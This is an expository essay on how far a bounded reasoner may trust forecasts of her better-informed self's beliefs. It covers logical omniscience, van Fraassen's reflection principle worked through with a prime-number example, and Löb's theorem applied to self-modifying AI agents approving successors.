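# Trusting a forecast of what your smarter self would believe when you cannot prove the answer

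## Believing what you cannot derive

People often need an opinion on a question before they can work out the answer. A mathematician chooses a conjecture to spend a year on, and a chess player with ten seconds left picks a move. They can rely on a sense of what they would conclude with more time. Whether that sense can justify a belief now is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The answer depends on how probability applies to logic and mathematics, and on how far a person may trust opinions she does not yet hold.

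Suppose someone must say at once whether a 300-digit number, picked at random by a friend, is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). The number ends in 7, so she knows that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, but she can see nothing else useful. A computer could answer in a moment, but she doesn't have one, and working it out by hand would take too long. Still, she has a hunch that a calculation would show the number to be composite (not prime). The hunch has some basis, because primes become rarer among larger numbers at a rate that mathematicians know.

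The guesser's opinion is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bets give credences a practical meaning. Under the rule Pettigrew (2020) uses in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, a person with credence p in a claim must be willing to pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. Suppose the guesser's credence in "composite" is 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for "prime". She is a bounded agent, meaning that, like every actual reasoner, she has limited time, memory and computing power.

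The guesser's remaining doubt is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. The digits in front of her and the rules of arithmetic leave only one possible answer, but she is still unsure what it is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how this differs from other doubt, using a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking will not reveal it. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, we could work out the output by thinking alone. An agent could have a complete mathematical description of her universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from it.

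### The problem of logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for her state of mind. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace the problem to two rules that follow from the axioms. The first is that a person must be at least as confident in a claim's consequences as in the claim itself, so someone who is 80% confident that it is raining must be at least 80% confident that it is raining or snowing. The second is that every tautology, a statement true by logic alone, must have a credence of 1. Both rules seem harmless when the logic is easy, but they also apply when it is hard.

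Garrabrant and colleagues show the effect in a few lines. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The rule about consequences then gives

Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ),

so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that one and one make two. The same goes for the 300-digit number. If it is composite, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anyone certain of the axioms must give "composite" a credence of 1. If it is prime, she must give "composite" a credence of 0. A credence of 0.95 is wrong in either case. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience: by the standard theory, an agent is rational only if she is already certain of every logical truth and every consequence of what she is certain of.

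The main arguments for having credences obey probability theory also imply this demand, so we can't dismiss it as a quirk of the formalism. According to the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they commit their owner to bets that together guarantee a loss. The guesser's credence of 0.05 in "prime" commits her to paying 4 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is prime. If the number is composite, that ticket pays in no logically possible world. If it is prime, the same is true of the ticket on "composite" that she would have bought for 94 cents. Pettigrew describes a parallel argument from accuracy, in which some other set of credences is sure to be closer to the truth than hers.

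Pettigrew's way out builds on a suggestion that the philosopher Ian Hacking made in 1967. Both arguments depend on a guarantee that holds across some range of possible worlds. The standard versions count only the logically possible ones. Pettigrew counts every world that the agent has not yet ruled out by observing, reasoning or any other mental work. For the guesser, these include worlds where the number is prime and worlds where it is composite, so she faces no loss that is guaranteed across all of them. His example is a first-year logic student who meets Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), and starts to draw up its truth table. The student is surely not irrational to be less than certain at first, or to grow more certain as each of the four rows comes out true. On this account, an ideal agent with no limits on computing or storage must still be logically omniscient.

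That seems right, but Skipper and Bjerring object that Hacking's original version doesn't require the agent to make any inference, however trivial, so the theory could describe someone with no grasp of logic at all. Requiring every trivial inference would demand too much, because a long proof is a chain of trivial steps. An agent who had drawn every trivial inference from her beliefs, and from the conclusions those inferences gave her, would have reached everything that can be proved from them. Skipper and Bjerring therefore measure an agent by the number n of steps she can perform. For example, getting from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A takes two uses of the rule that lets one infer X from "X and Y". An agent with n = 2 can therefore reach A, but one with n = 1 can't, even though each step on its own is easy for both.

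The step count does not supply a credence for claims beyond the agent's reach, and the 300-digit number is far beyond the guesser's. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about earlier proposals that suspend the rule about consequences until a proof is found. Those proposals leave open what to believe in the meantime. Under theories of this sort, the guesser is not irrational to have a credence of 0.95, but she would not be irrational at 0.3 either. If her hunch about the calculation carries information, she could use it to choose among the permitted credences.

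Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that impossible worlds explain much. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend points out the bishop move that follows and shows that both of the player's possible replies lose. The player already knew how the bishop moves and could have checked each reply. Schwarz asks what the impossible situation in which the move was safe would look like, and finds no plausible answer. He thinks this is a failure of access, in which the player had all the information but did not put it together in a form he could act on. Schwarz does not claim to have a better model, and he is unsure that a simple one exists. His description of the case is still persuasive, and it also applies to the number, since a guesser who had finished the calculation would have learned nothing about the world outside her room.

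### Better selves

Her hunch is about what such a guesser would say. The better self is the version of the agent whose belief she is trying to forecast. Its verdict is the credence or answer it would reach, and a self-forecast is the agent's present estimate of that verdict, made without deriving it.

A later self may be better placed because she has more evidence. By tomorrow night, the guesser will know whether it rained. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of observations, covers this case, and the earlier self made no mistake, since the rain had not yet fallen. A later self may also be better placed because she has thought longer about the same evidence. In this case, the earlier self already had everything the answer depends on and lacked only time or skill. Most real changes of mind involve both. If the guesser reads on a laptop that the number is composite,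 she has made an observation and is trusting a machine, but if she finds a factor by hand, she has only reasoned. Longer thought is the harder case for a theory of justified belief because standard probability theory treats learning this way as impossible.

It also matters whether the better self will ever exist. The actual later self is the guesser this evening, after some hours of long division. She may be tired and may have made a mistake on the fourth page. She may not have finished, in which case her verdict will be another credence short of certainty. But somebody can compare her verdict with the forecast. The ideal self is a hypothetical version of the agent with the same evidence and far greater power to reason from it. She makes no mistakes, but nobody can get her verdict to check the forecast. At the limit, her beliefs are close to what Garrabrant and colleagues describe as the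 beliefs a reasoner would have with infinite time to think, which are consistent and give every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0.

The actual and ideal selves agree about the 300-digit number as soon as the actual self finishes a correct calculation. On other questions they may never agree. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed, may not be settled in the lifetime of anyone now working on it, but an ideal self would know the answer if a proof or disproof exists.

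A guesser whose self-forecast is 0.95 expects the calculation to make her certain that the claim is true or certain that it is false, not to leave her 95% sure. The 0.95 is the probability she gives to becoming certain that it is true.

### Intuition, proof and the road to the airport

Here, "intuition" means an estimate of a verdict, reached without a derivation that anyone could check. An intuition can still have reasons behind it. The guesser knows that most large numbers are composite, but cannot derive from that whether this number is.

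*Public Positions and Private Guts*, an essay on how beliefs pass from one person to another, describes the kind of formal argument the guesser lacks. The speaker adds one small step at a time to what the listeners already accept, and a listener who cannot see how a step follows may stop the speaker and ask them to fill the gap. Because no single step is surprising, the conclusion can be very surprising and still be as trustworthy as the premises. If the guesser produced two factors, anybody could multiply them to check her answer. She has only a hunch, so other people have to ask how often her hunches of this kind turn out right.

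Proof also justifies a degree of confidence that intuition does not. Garrabrant and colleagues list having no extreme beliefs about a mathematical claim without a proof as one mark of good reasoning. This would keep the probability of a hunch strictly between 0 and 1, however strong the hunch feels. Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own soundness, also prevents an agent from gaining certainty by proving in advance that whatever her smarter self proves will be true.

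Mathematicians rely on intuition as well as proof. *Public Positions and Private Guts* compares an automatic theorem prover with an experienced mathematician. The prover works outward from the axioms, justifies every step, and produces many results, almost all irrelevant to the goal. The mathematician has a vague sense of what the proof will look like and sketches an argument whose details are wrong but fixable. If that picture is accurate, a trained mathematician can sometimes tell where a line of reasoning will lead well before she can write it down.

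You can sometimes predict how a process will end without working through its steps, though usually you can't. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, yet you are confident that you will arrive. You would be just as confident if your friend lived in another district and every turn were different. Your confidence rests on a few abstract facts about the driver: he wants you to catch your flight, he plans well enough to get you there, and he knows the city. Yudkowsky's other example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player guessing the next move of Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster can only choose the best move she can find, so her guess in any given position is the same for both. She can still expect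 Kasparov to beat the grandmaster.

A better self is like the driver. If the guesser's later self wants the truth, calculates carefully and has a method that suits the question, the guesser can expect her to get the answer right without foreseeing any of the working. But the passenger knows the destination before she gets into the car, whereas the guesser doesn't know whether the answer is "prime" or "composite", and her later self's competence alone doesn't help her choose. For that she needs evidence about the number, which in her case is the scarcity of primes. Numbers of this size are mostly composite and a careful calculation gets such things right, so a careful calculation will most likely come out "composite". If the later self is careless, the scarcity of primes is a much weaker guide to her verdict.

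The later self adds almost nothing in the case of the 300-digit number, because the scarcity of primes supports "composite" directly. The later self matters more in a case like the mathematician's, where a person has a feel for where her thinking is heading but cannot name the fact that gives her that feeling. Her forecast may be her only way to get at what she knows, or it may be wishful thinking that feels the same to her.

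We need to settle what entitles an agent to rely on a self-forecast at all when she cannot produce the reasoning it predicts, and how far the forecast should move her credence towards the verdict she expects.

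## From a forecast of a better self's belief to a belief now

A reflection principle is a rule that ties a person's present credence to the credence she expects from a better-placed self. The philosopher van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a version that he first proposed in 1984. Let A be any claim, and let c be the credence in A that she will have at some later time, say this evening. Then

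Pr(A | c = x) = x.

The left-hand side is her present credence in A on the supposition that her evening credence in A will be x. On the supposition that she will be 70% confident in A this evening, she should be 70% confident in it now.

She rarely knows what x will be, so she has to average over the possibilities. Suppose she is sure that she will have some exact credence in A this evening. By the law of total probability, she can split her present credence according to what the evening credence might be:

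Pr(A) = Σ Pr(c = x) × Pr(A | c = x),

with one term in the sum for each possible x. The conditional form lets her put x in place of the last factor, which gives

Pr(A) = Σ Pr(c = x) × x.

The right-hand side is the expected value of her evening credence, meaning the average of the values it might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If her self-forecast is such an average, her credence now should equal it.

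Matching the average doesn't guarantee the conditional form. Suppose her credence is 0.5 now, and she expects it to be either 0.9 or 0.1 by the end of the evening, with equal chances. Her current credence equals the average of the two. But she may also think that she gets carried away in the evenings, so that only 70% of the claims she then holds at 0.9 are true, as are 30% of those she holds at 0.1. In that case, on the supposition that her evening credence will be 0.9, her credence now should be 0.7, while the conditional form requires 0.9. The conditional form suits only a later self whom she takes to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the claims she holds at 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other credence.

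### A number with no small factors

Suppose the guesser with the 300-digit number has had time to test each of the 168 primes below 1,000, and none of them divides it. About one in 690 numbers of that size is prime. A theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874 implies that about one number in 12.3 has no prime factor below 1,000. All the 300-digit primes are among these, so passing the test makes her number about 12.3 times as likely to be prime, which raises the probability from 1/690 to 12.3/690, or about 1.8%.

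She could keep dividing by larger primes, up to 1,000,000. Mertens' theorem implies that about half the numbers with no factor below 1,000 also have none below 1,000,000. Of 10,000 numbers that pass her first test, about 178 are prime. The longer search would find a factor in about 5,000, all of them composite. The other 5,000 would include all 178 primes, so each would have about a 3.6% chance of being prime. Her later credence in "prime" will therefore be 0 or 3.6%, with equal chances, and the average is 1.8%, the same as her credence now.

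The average is the same however far she plans to search:

| Search covers primes up to | Chance that no factor turns up | Credence in "prime" if none does | Expected later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1/4 | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Every possible factor | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |

In the last row, a complete search would most likely end in "composite", with a credence of 0 in "prime". The guesser should not adopt that credence now just because she will probably reach it later. Someone with a credence of 0 in "prime" would sell, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. If she sold one such ticket on each of 1,000 numbers that had passed the first test, she would take in $1 and pay out about $18. Her credence would also stay at 0 even if a search up to a trillion found no divisor, because Bayes' theorem never raises a credence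 from 0.

If somebody only wants her to say "prime" or "composite", she should give the verdict her smarter self would most likely reach. But she would be wrong to be as certain of it as her smarter self would be.

### The betting argument

Someone who breaks the rule will accept trades that together lose money whatever happens. Van Fraassen introduces the idea with a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he gives three marbles for one block. A year later he buys three marbles back for nine blocks. He ends up with as many marbles as he started with and eight fewer blocks, though each swap seemed fair to him when he made it.

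Bets can replace the toys. Suppose the guesser has tried every prime below 1,000 but still has her old credence of 5% in "prime". She knows that by evening she will have searched up to a million and looked up how rare primes are, and that her credence will then be either 0 or 3.6%. This afternoon she pays 4.9 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is prime. In the evening, whatever the search finds, she will gladly sell it for 3.7 cents. She is sure to lose 1.2 cents, and she can work that out in the afternoon.

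She loses because 5% lies outside the range of credences she might have in the evening. Van Fraassen's general form of the principle rules out only this kind of mistake, by requiring that a person's present opinion fall within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. He words it that way so that it also covers people whose credences are too vague to average.

Where the credences are exact, a side bet turns smaller mistakes into a sure loss. Suppose her afternoon credence in "prime" is 3%, which is inside the range but above the average. She pays 2.9 cents for the ticket on "prime". She also sells, for 1.9 cents, a second ticket that pays 3.6 cents if the search finds no factor. She gives that an even chance, so she values the second ticket at 1.8 cents and considers 1.9 a good price. She is now down 1 cent. If the search finds a factor, both tickets are worthless and she stays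 down 1 cent. If it finds none, she pays out 3.6 cents on the second ticket and sells the first for 3.7, which leaves her down 0.9 cents.

One could object that Pierino will foresee the loss and refuse the second swap. Van Fraassen answers that this changes the story, in which the boy knows he will find that swap fair. Even so, van Fraassen no longer bases the principle on betting arguments. He thinks the model of decision-making they assume may be too simple to apply directly to much, and he keeps them only to make the problem vivid.

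Instead, he asks us to imagine a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's own manual for handling overnight data guarantees that his morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever the data are. People who can't wait for the morning forecast use the evening one as the best available estimate of it, and his manual shows that his evening figure is too high. This argument seems better than the one about bets, because it depends only on what people want a forecast for. It also fits the guesser, who likewise needs her credence because she has to act before the calculation is finished.

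### How much change a person may foresee

The rule limits the probability a person should give to her own credence rising by a given factor. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts this limit at 1/x for an x-fold increase. A person should therefore give at most a 50% chance to her credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its ever growing tenfold.

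To see why, suppose her credence is 4% and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will later be 8% or more. Those cases alone add at least 4.8% to the average, and the other cases can't lower it because no credence is below 0. The average would therefore be above 4%, which breaks the rule. The limit applies to a doubling at any point, since she could stop thinking about the question as soon as her credence doubled, and the average would still have to be 4%.

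The search for factors reaches the limit exactly, because the credence in "prime" either rises or falls to 0. It has a one-in-two chance of doubling and a one-in-four chance of growing fourfold.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. Carlsmith uses the limit to test opinions that people hold too casually. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that the article would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

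The guesser can still guess which way her credence will move. In Carlsmith's example, a newspaper reader is 99% confident that a candidate has won an election. Before opening the paper, she can be 99% confident that her credence will rise. But it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. The guesser is in the same position before a complete search, when she is 98.2% sure that her credence in "prime" will drop.

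Usually you should expect to move towards what you already think is true. Carlsmith gives an exception that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you are 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your credence that you will die is 8%. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You can therefore be 80% sure that you will see no sign and that your credence in dying will rise to 10%, even though you think you will probably live. The 20% chance that you will see the sign, and your credence will drop to 0, balances this small rise.

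Some accounts of the principle overstate this point. An essay on changing one's mind, published by the website Edge, holds that it should be impossible to predict how one's beliefs will change, and that ideally they would follow a random walk, as the stock market does. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* develops the comparison. A trader who foresees what everyone will believe about a company next week can profit by trading on it today, and her trades push today's price towards next week's. Likewise, a reasoner who can foresee anything about her own later opinion should use it immediately.

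The comparison works if we read it as a claim about averages. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the company wins a lawsuit and nothing if it loses, and everyone gives the company a 98% chance of winning. Leaving aside interest and any premium for risk, the share trades at $98. Its price will almost certainly rise by $2 next, but traders can't make money on average from knowing this, because the 2% chance of losing $98 offsets the 98% chance of gaining $2.

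The average has to cover every future, including those in which she has no credence. A reader's comment on the same essay gives the example of a patient with a tumour. If she is alive next year, she will be more confident that it was benign. She can foresee this now, but it gives her no reason to raise her credence today, because in many of the futures where the tumour is malignant she will have died and will have no credence. The derivation of the expected-value form excludes this case by assuming that she will have some credence later.

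It also assumes that her credence will change for good reasons. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) describes van Fraassen's original principle as covering learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. Under the *Edge* essay's rule, a person defers to a future self only if that self is better informed and at least as rational, which excludes anyone who expects to be brainwashed or to forget.

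### Deferring to an ideal self

The guesser's evening self will exist and can trade with other people, but her ideal self never will. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes a reflection principle for this case, called Ideal Reflection. He wants to make sense of how effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact to discover. On his reading, "the" expected value is the one our ideal selves would assign, which we don't know but can have expectations about.

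Clifton states the rule for comparisons because people often can't put a number on such things. Let X and Y be two unknown quantities, such as the total welfare that each of two projects would produce, and let E*[X] and E*[Y] be the ideal agent's expectations of them. We should rank X above Y in expectation exactly when our expectation of E*[X] is higher than our expectation of E*[Y]. When we do have numbers, the same idea gives a rule for credences. Let X be 1 if the claim A is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of X is then the credence in A, so a person's credence in A should equal her expectation of the ideal self's credence in A.

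Clifton admits that he cannot fully say what makes a rough comparison one of expectations rather than medians or most likely values. The distinction matters for the 300-digit number because the ideal self is 98.2% likely to have a credence of 0 in "prime", so 0 is both the median and the most likely verdict. Someone who compared bets by their median verdicts would think a ticket on "prime" no better than a ticket on "2 + 2 = 5". Clifton suggests that a comparison of expectations has to weigh the size of each outcome by its plausibility, however crudely, and that would give the ticket on "prime" some value.

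Ideal Reflection looks like the law of total expectation, a theorem of probability, and Clifton warns that it isn't. The theorem is about evidence a person has yet to receive:

E[X] = E[ E[X | future evidence] ].

A coherent agent's expectation for X equals the average of the expectations she would have after each possible observation. In Ideal Reflection, by contrast, the evidence stays fixed and only the reasoning improves.

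The warning matters because it means the proof does not apply to the guesser. Breaking the law of total expectation contradicts the axioms of probability. But the guesser already violates those axioms by being unsure of the ideal self's verdict on a question of arithmetic, so a theorem about people who obey them can't settle what she should do next. Pettigrew's approach would restore part of the theorem, because it counts as possible the worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out by reasoning. The search finds a factor in some of those worlds and not in others, and the guesser can average over them as she would over possible observations.

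The betting argument has a different problem. It needs a second trade, which the guesser makes in the evening with her evening credence. No ideal self is ever there to sell the ticket, so a person who ignores Ideal Reflection doesn't face that kind of sure loss. The remaining argument for the rule is that the ideal self is a better judge. Clifton argues that if we already defer to later selves who are better placed than we are, we may as well defer to the best-placed self of all. He calls the rule plausible but does not claim to have proved it, and he doubts that there is a single ideal self to defer to.

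### When the rule has work to do

A perfectly coherent agent would get nothing from either rule. Van Fraassen points out that an agent who changes her credences only by Bayes' theorem satisfies reflection. After observing E, her new credence in A is her old credence in A given E, and by the law of total probability, the average of these possible new credences equals her credence now. This assumes that she knows her own credences and how she will revise them. Van Fraassen found it strange that critics attacked reflection but had never raised the same objections to updating by Bayes' theorem, which implies it. On a question of arithmetic, such an agent has nothing to learn, because she is already as certain of the answer as her ideal self would be.

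A bounded agent can estimate a probability in more than one way, and her estimates can disagree. The guesser's first hunch gave the number a 5% chance of being prime. She could also have estimated how often a finished calculation would come out "prime" for numbers not divisible by 2 or 5, but she didn't notice this option. Because primes are scarce, her answer would have been about 0.4%.

In an example from van Fraassen, he has just read a convincing article and is 98% confident that croissants are healthy, but he knows that he often changes his mind about this sort of thing. Almost any change from 98% is downwards, so unless the lower figures are very unlikely, his average later credence is well below 98%, which breaks the rule. He thinks he may avoid this problem because his later opinion could be too vague to average. But someone who has a definite credence of 98% and has often changed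 their mind about diet should probably lower it.

Carlsmith found a similar conflict in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems did exist. When he imagined actually facing machines that exceeded people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than 8% implied, so he decided that his 5% estimate had been too low. He explains that a distant possibility, considered in the abstract, often doesn't provoke the reaction it would close up.

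The rule requires the two figures to agree, but it doesn't determine which one should change. Carlsmith could have kept his 5% and concluded that his later fear would be excessive, just as someone with a phobia of flying can predict her fear on the plane and rightly judge it excessive. He trusted the later reaction because his later self would have seen much more. The guesser should trust her forecast over her hunch because she can count primes. Both choices depend on judging which estimate is based on better information.

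### Skipping the homework

Based on all this, *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* recommends a bold general policy of adopting now whatever view you know you will hold at the end of your studies. It quotes a remark about exercises in which a student works out, a few dozen times over, how to drain money from agents who break the rules of expected utility (the standard theory of rational choice). Told that the exercises would convince him, Yudkowsky would supposedly say that he could see how doing them would change his mind, and would change it at once without doing them.

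The advice is right when every possible result of the study would lead you to the same belief. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of a closed box. If you would believe a claim after seeing anything you can imagine finding inside, you should believe it before you open the box, provided your imagination is good. This is van Fraassen's range rule applied to a range with one value.

Usually the range is wider, and then "expected" in the essay's phrase "expected conclusions" has to mean the average. The guesser who skips the search and adopts its average result stays at 1.8%. An objection in another comment is that nobody can become omniscient by adopting the beliefs of an omniscient future self. The averaging rule is consistent with this. An omniscient self knows whether the number is prime, but the guesser's expectation of that self's credence is still 1.8%, so she learns nothing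 by thinking about that self.

She also gives something up by skipping the search. Suppose someone offers her a ticket on "prime" for 3 cents. At 1.8% she should turn it down. If she searches up to a million first, she will turn it down half the time, but the other half she will buy a ticket worth 3.6 cents to her and gain 0.6 cents. Before this bet, the search is worth about 0.3 cents to her, so she should skip it if she values the time and trouble at more than that. Homework can also have value that no credence reflects, because a student who has drained money from thirty imaginary agents has practiced recognizing agents who can be exploited.

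The essay argues that if you can foresee that something will persuade you later, it should persuade you now. This holds when you foresee the reasons. A student who can already see how the exercises will go has the argument, so she is no longer forecasting. But the guesser doesn't foresee a factor, and the passenger on the way to the airport doesn't foresee the turns. They can predict where the process will end without knowing the reasons that will lead there. To adopt the verdict now, they need some reason to think the process will get things right, which the reflection principle assumes but doesn't provide.

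## Why an agent cannot prove that its better self is right

The best reason to trust a process would be a proof that it can't go wrong. If the guesser could prove this afternoon that everything she will prove this evening is true, she could rely on the evening's answer without foreseeing how she will reach it. She would be proving that her own methods are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent proof system with a reasonable amount of arithmetic can prove its own soundness, even though most people who use arithmetic take its soundness for granted.

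### Löb's theorem

Suppose the guesser reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms and rules for the whole numbers. Write □X for "Peano arithmetic proves X". To trust the system about X is to accept

□X → X,

which means that if there is a proof of X, then X is true. Löb's theorem says that if the system proves □X → X, then it also proves X. The same holds for any system that extends Peano arithmetic.

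Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis. It seems safe to claim that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true. But if our proof system proves this claim, then by Löb's theorem it also proves the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence about itself. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets arithmetic express facts about its own proofs. For any X, this coding makes it possible to construct a sentence S that amounts to "If S is provable, then X". Now assume that the system proves □X → X. It can then reason as follows:

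1. Suppose S is provable. Checking the proof of S shows that S is provable, which is the condition that S itself lays down. S and its condition together give X. So if S is provable, X is provable.
2. By assumption, if X is provable, X is true. Together with step 1, this means that if S is provable, then X.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, S is provable. By step 2, X follows.

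The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. We can dismiss Curry's paradox by denying that its sentence makes a proper claim, but we can't dismiss Löb's argument that way, because S refers to provability instead of truth, and arithmetic can express provability. The only step left to give up is the assumption that the system proves □X → X.

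The four steps work for any X. Suppose X is "the number is prime". If the guesser's system proves that any proof of X would be correct, then it also proves that the number is prime, even though she has not tried dividing it by anything. The same reasoning applies to "the number is composite", so an agent that asserted its own soundness for every X would prove both claims, along with every other sentence in its language.

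A consistent agent cannot prove even the mildest form of self-trust. Let X be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

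The guesser can still prove some cases of □X → X. If she finds a factor, she has proved that the number is composite, and "if this is provable, it is true" follows because its second half is true. But she can prove this guarantee only for claims that she can also prove directly, so it never gives her an answer that she could not have proved without it.

### Limiting the length of the proof

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but the guesser only wants to trust proofs that she could finish in an evening. Critch shows that a general guarantee for short proofs, though weaker, leads to the same problem.

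Critch measures a proof's length in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be the maximum length allowed for its proof. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Critch showed that the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f(k) grows fast enough with k. For an efficiently designed proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k.

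For example, let p(k) be "k is prime", and let the limit on proof length be the square of the number of digits in k, which is 90,000 characters for a 300-digit number. If the guesser's system could prove that all primality proofs within this limit are correct, it would also prove that every number above some threshold is prime, which is false because half of those numbers are even. The limit doesn't prevent this because it grows without bound as k grows, so a guarantee for all k covers proofs of every length.

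A guarantee for one fixed limit is possible, for example by listing every text of up to 90,000 characters and checking whether any of them proves the claim. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, the number of such texts has more than 150,000 digits, so this would take longer than trying every possible factor of her number.

Critch's own application involves two copies of a program called FairBot playing a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit k, that the opponent will cooperate. The two copies cooperate when k is large, although most people expect each to wait for the other until both reach the limit and defect. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer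 scientists, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

The self-trust statement is provable in this case because the code makes it true. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This kind of reasoning is harmless when believing something makes it true. But believing that a number is prime does not make it prime, so an agent that could prove the same kind of statement about primes would prove falsehoods.

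### Approving a smarter successor

Computer scientists ran into the same limit when they asked how a program could safely replace itself with a better one. The old program can't check each of the new one's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would have little need for a replacement. Reasoning about such a successor is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, presents it as one part of making self-improving machines safe. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose what to do without entirely planning its future actions. Any bounded agent must be Vingean, including the passenger on the way to the airport.

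*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simple model of an agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing. A clever component, which the agent does not fully trust, suggests actions. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that its expected utility (how good its results are on average) is at least as high as the default's. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it follows the default.

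The designers can see why this is safe. The agent either follows the default or takes an action for which there is a proof that it is at least as good. If the proof system is sound, the agent never does worse than the default by its own estimates of utility.

Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a new version built in the same way. The designers' argument assumes that the proof system is sound. If both versions use the same system, the agent can reuse that argument only by proving its own system sound. If its designers add soundness as an axiom, the agent can prove by Löb's theorem that every possible action is at least as good as the new version's default, which would make that default the worst possible policy.

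If the designers leave the axiom out and use only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent avoids this absurd conclusion. But then it can't approve the new version, even when the change is obviously harmless. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) tries to avoid it with technical methods, but says they only partly resolve the underlying puzzles.

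An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Suppose T0 is ZFC, T1 is T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. But after seven replacements the agent has only T0 and can't approve another successor this way, so Fallenstein and Soares find the method unsatisfactory. It is also a strange model of a better self, because the better self would have fewer axioms than the guesser despite having more time.

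Fallenstein and Soares think another construction is more promising. It is an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is right about any claim that a computer-checkable condition holds at every step, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". An agent using these systems could go on approving successors forever, but only by relying on proofs of claims of this kind.

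Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait, which leaves it in the same position at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found an argument that waiting again is fine. It concludes that the button will get pressed eventually in both cases, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

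This is known as the procrastination paradox. The agent is like a person who puts off a job because she is sure she will do it tomorrow. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that waiting is safe, so in this case the Löbian obstacle prevents it from procrastinating. A good theory of self-trust has to let the agent rely on a later self's work while ensuring that some self does it.

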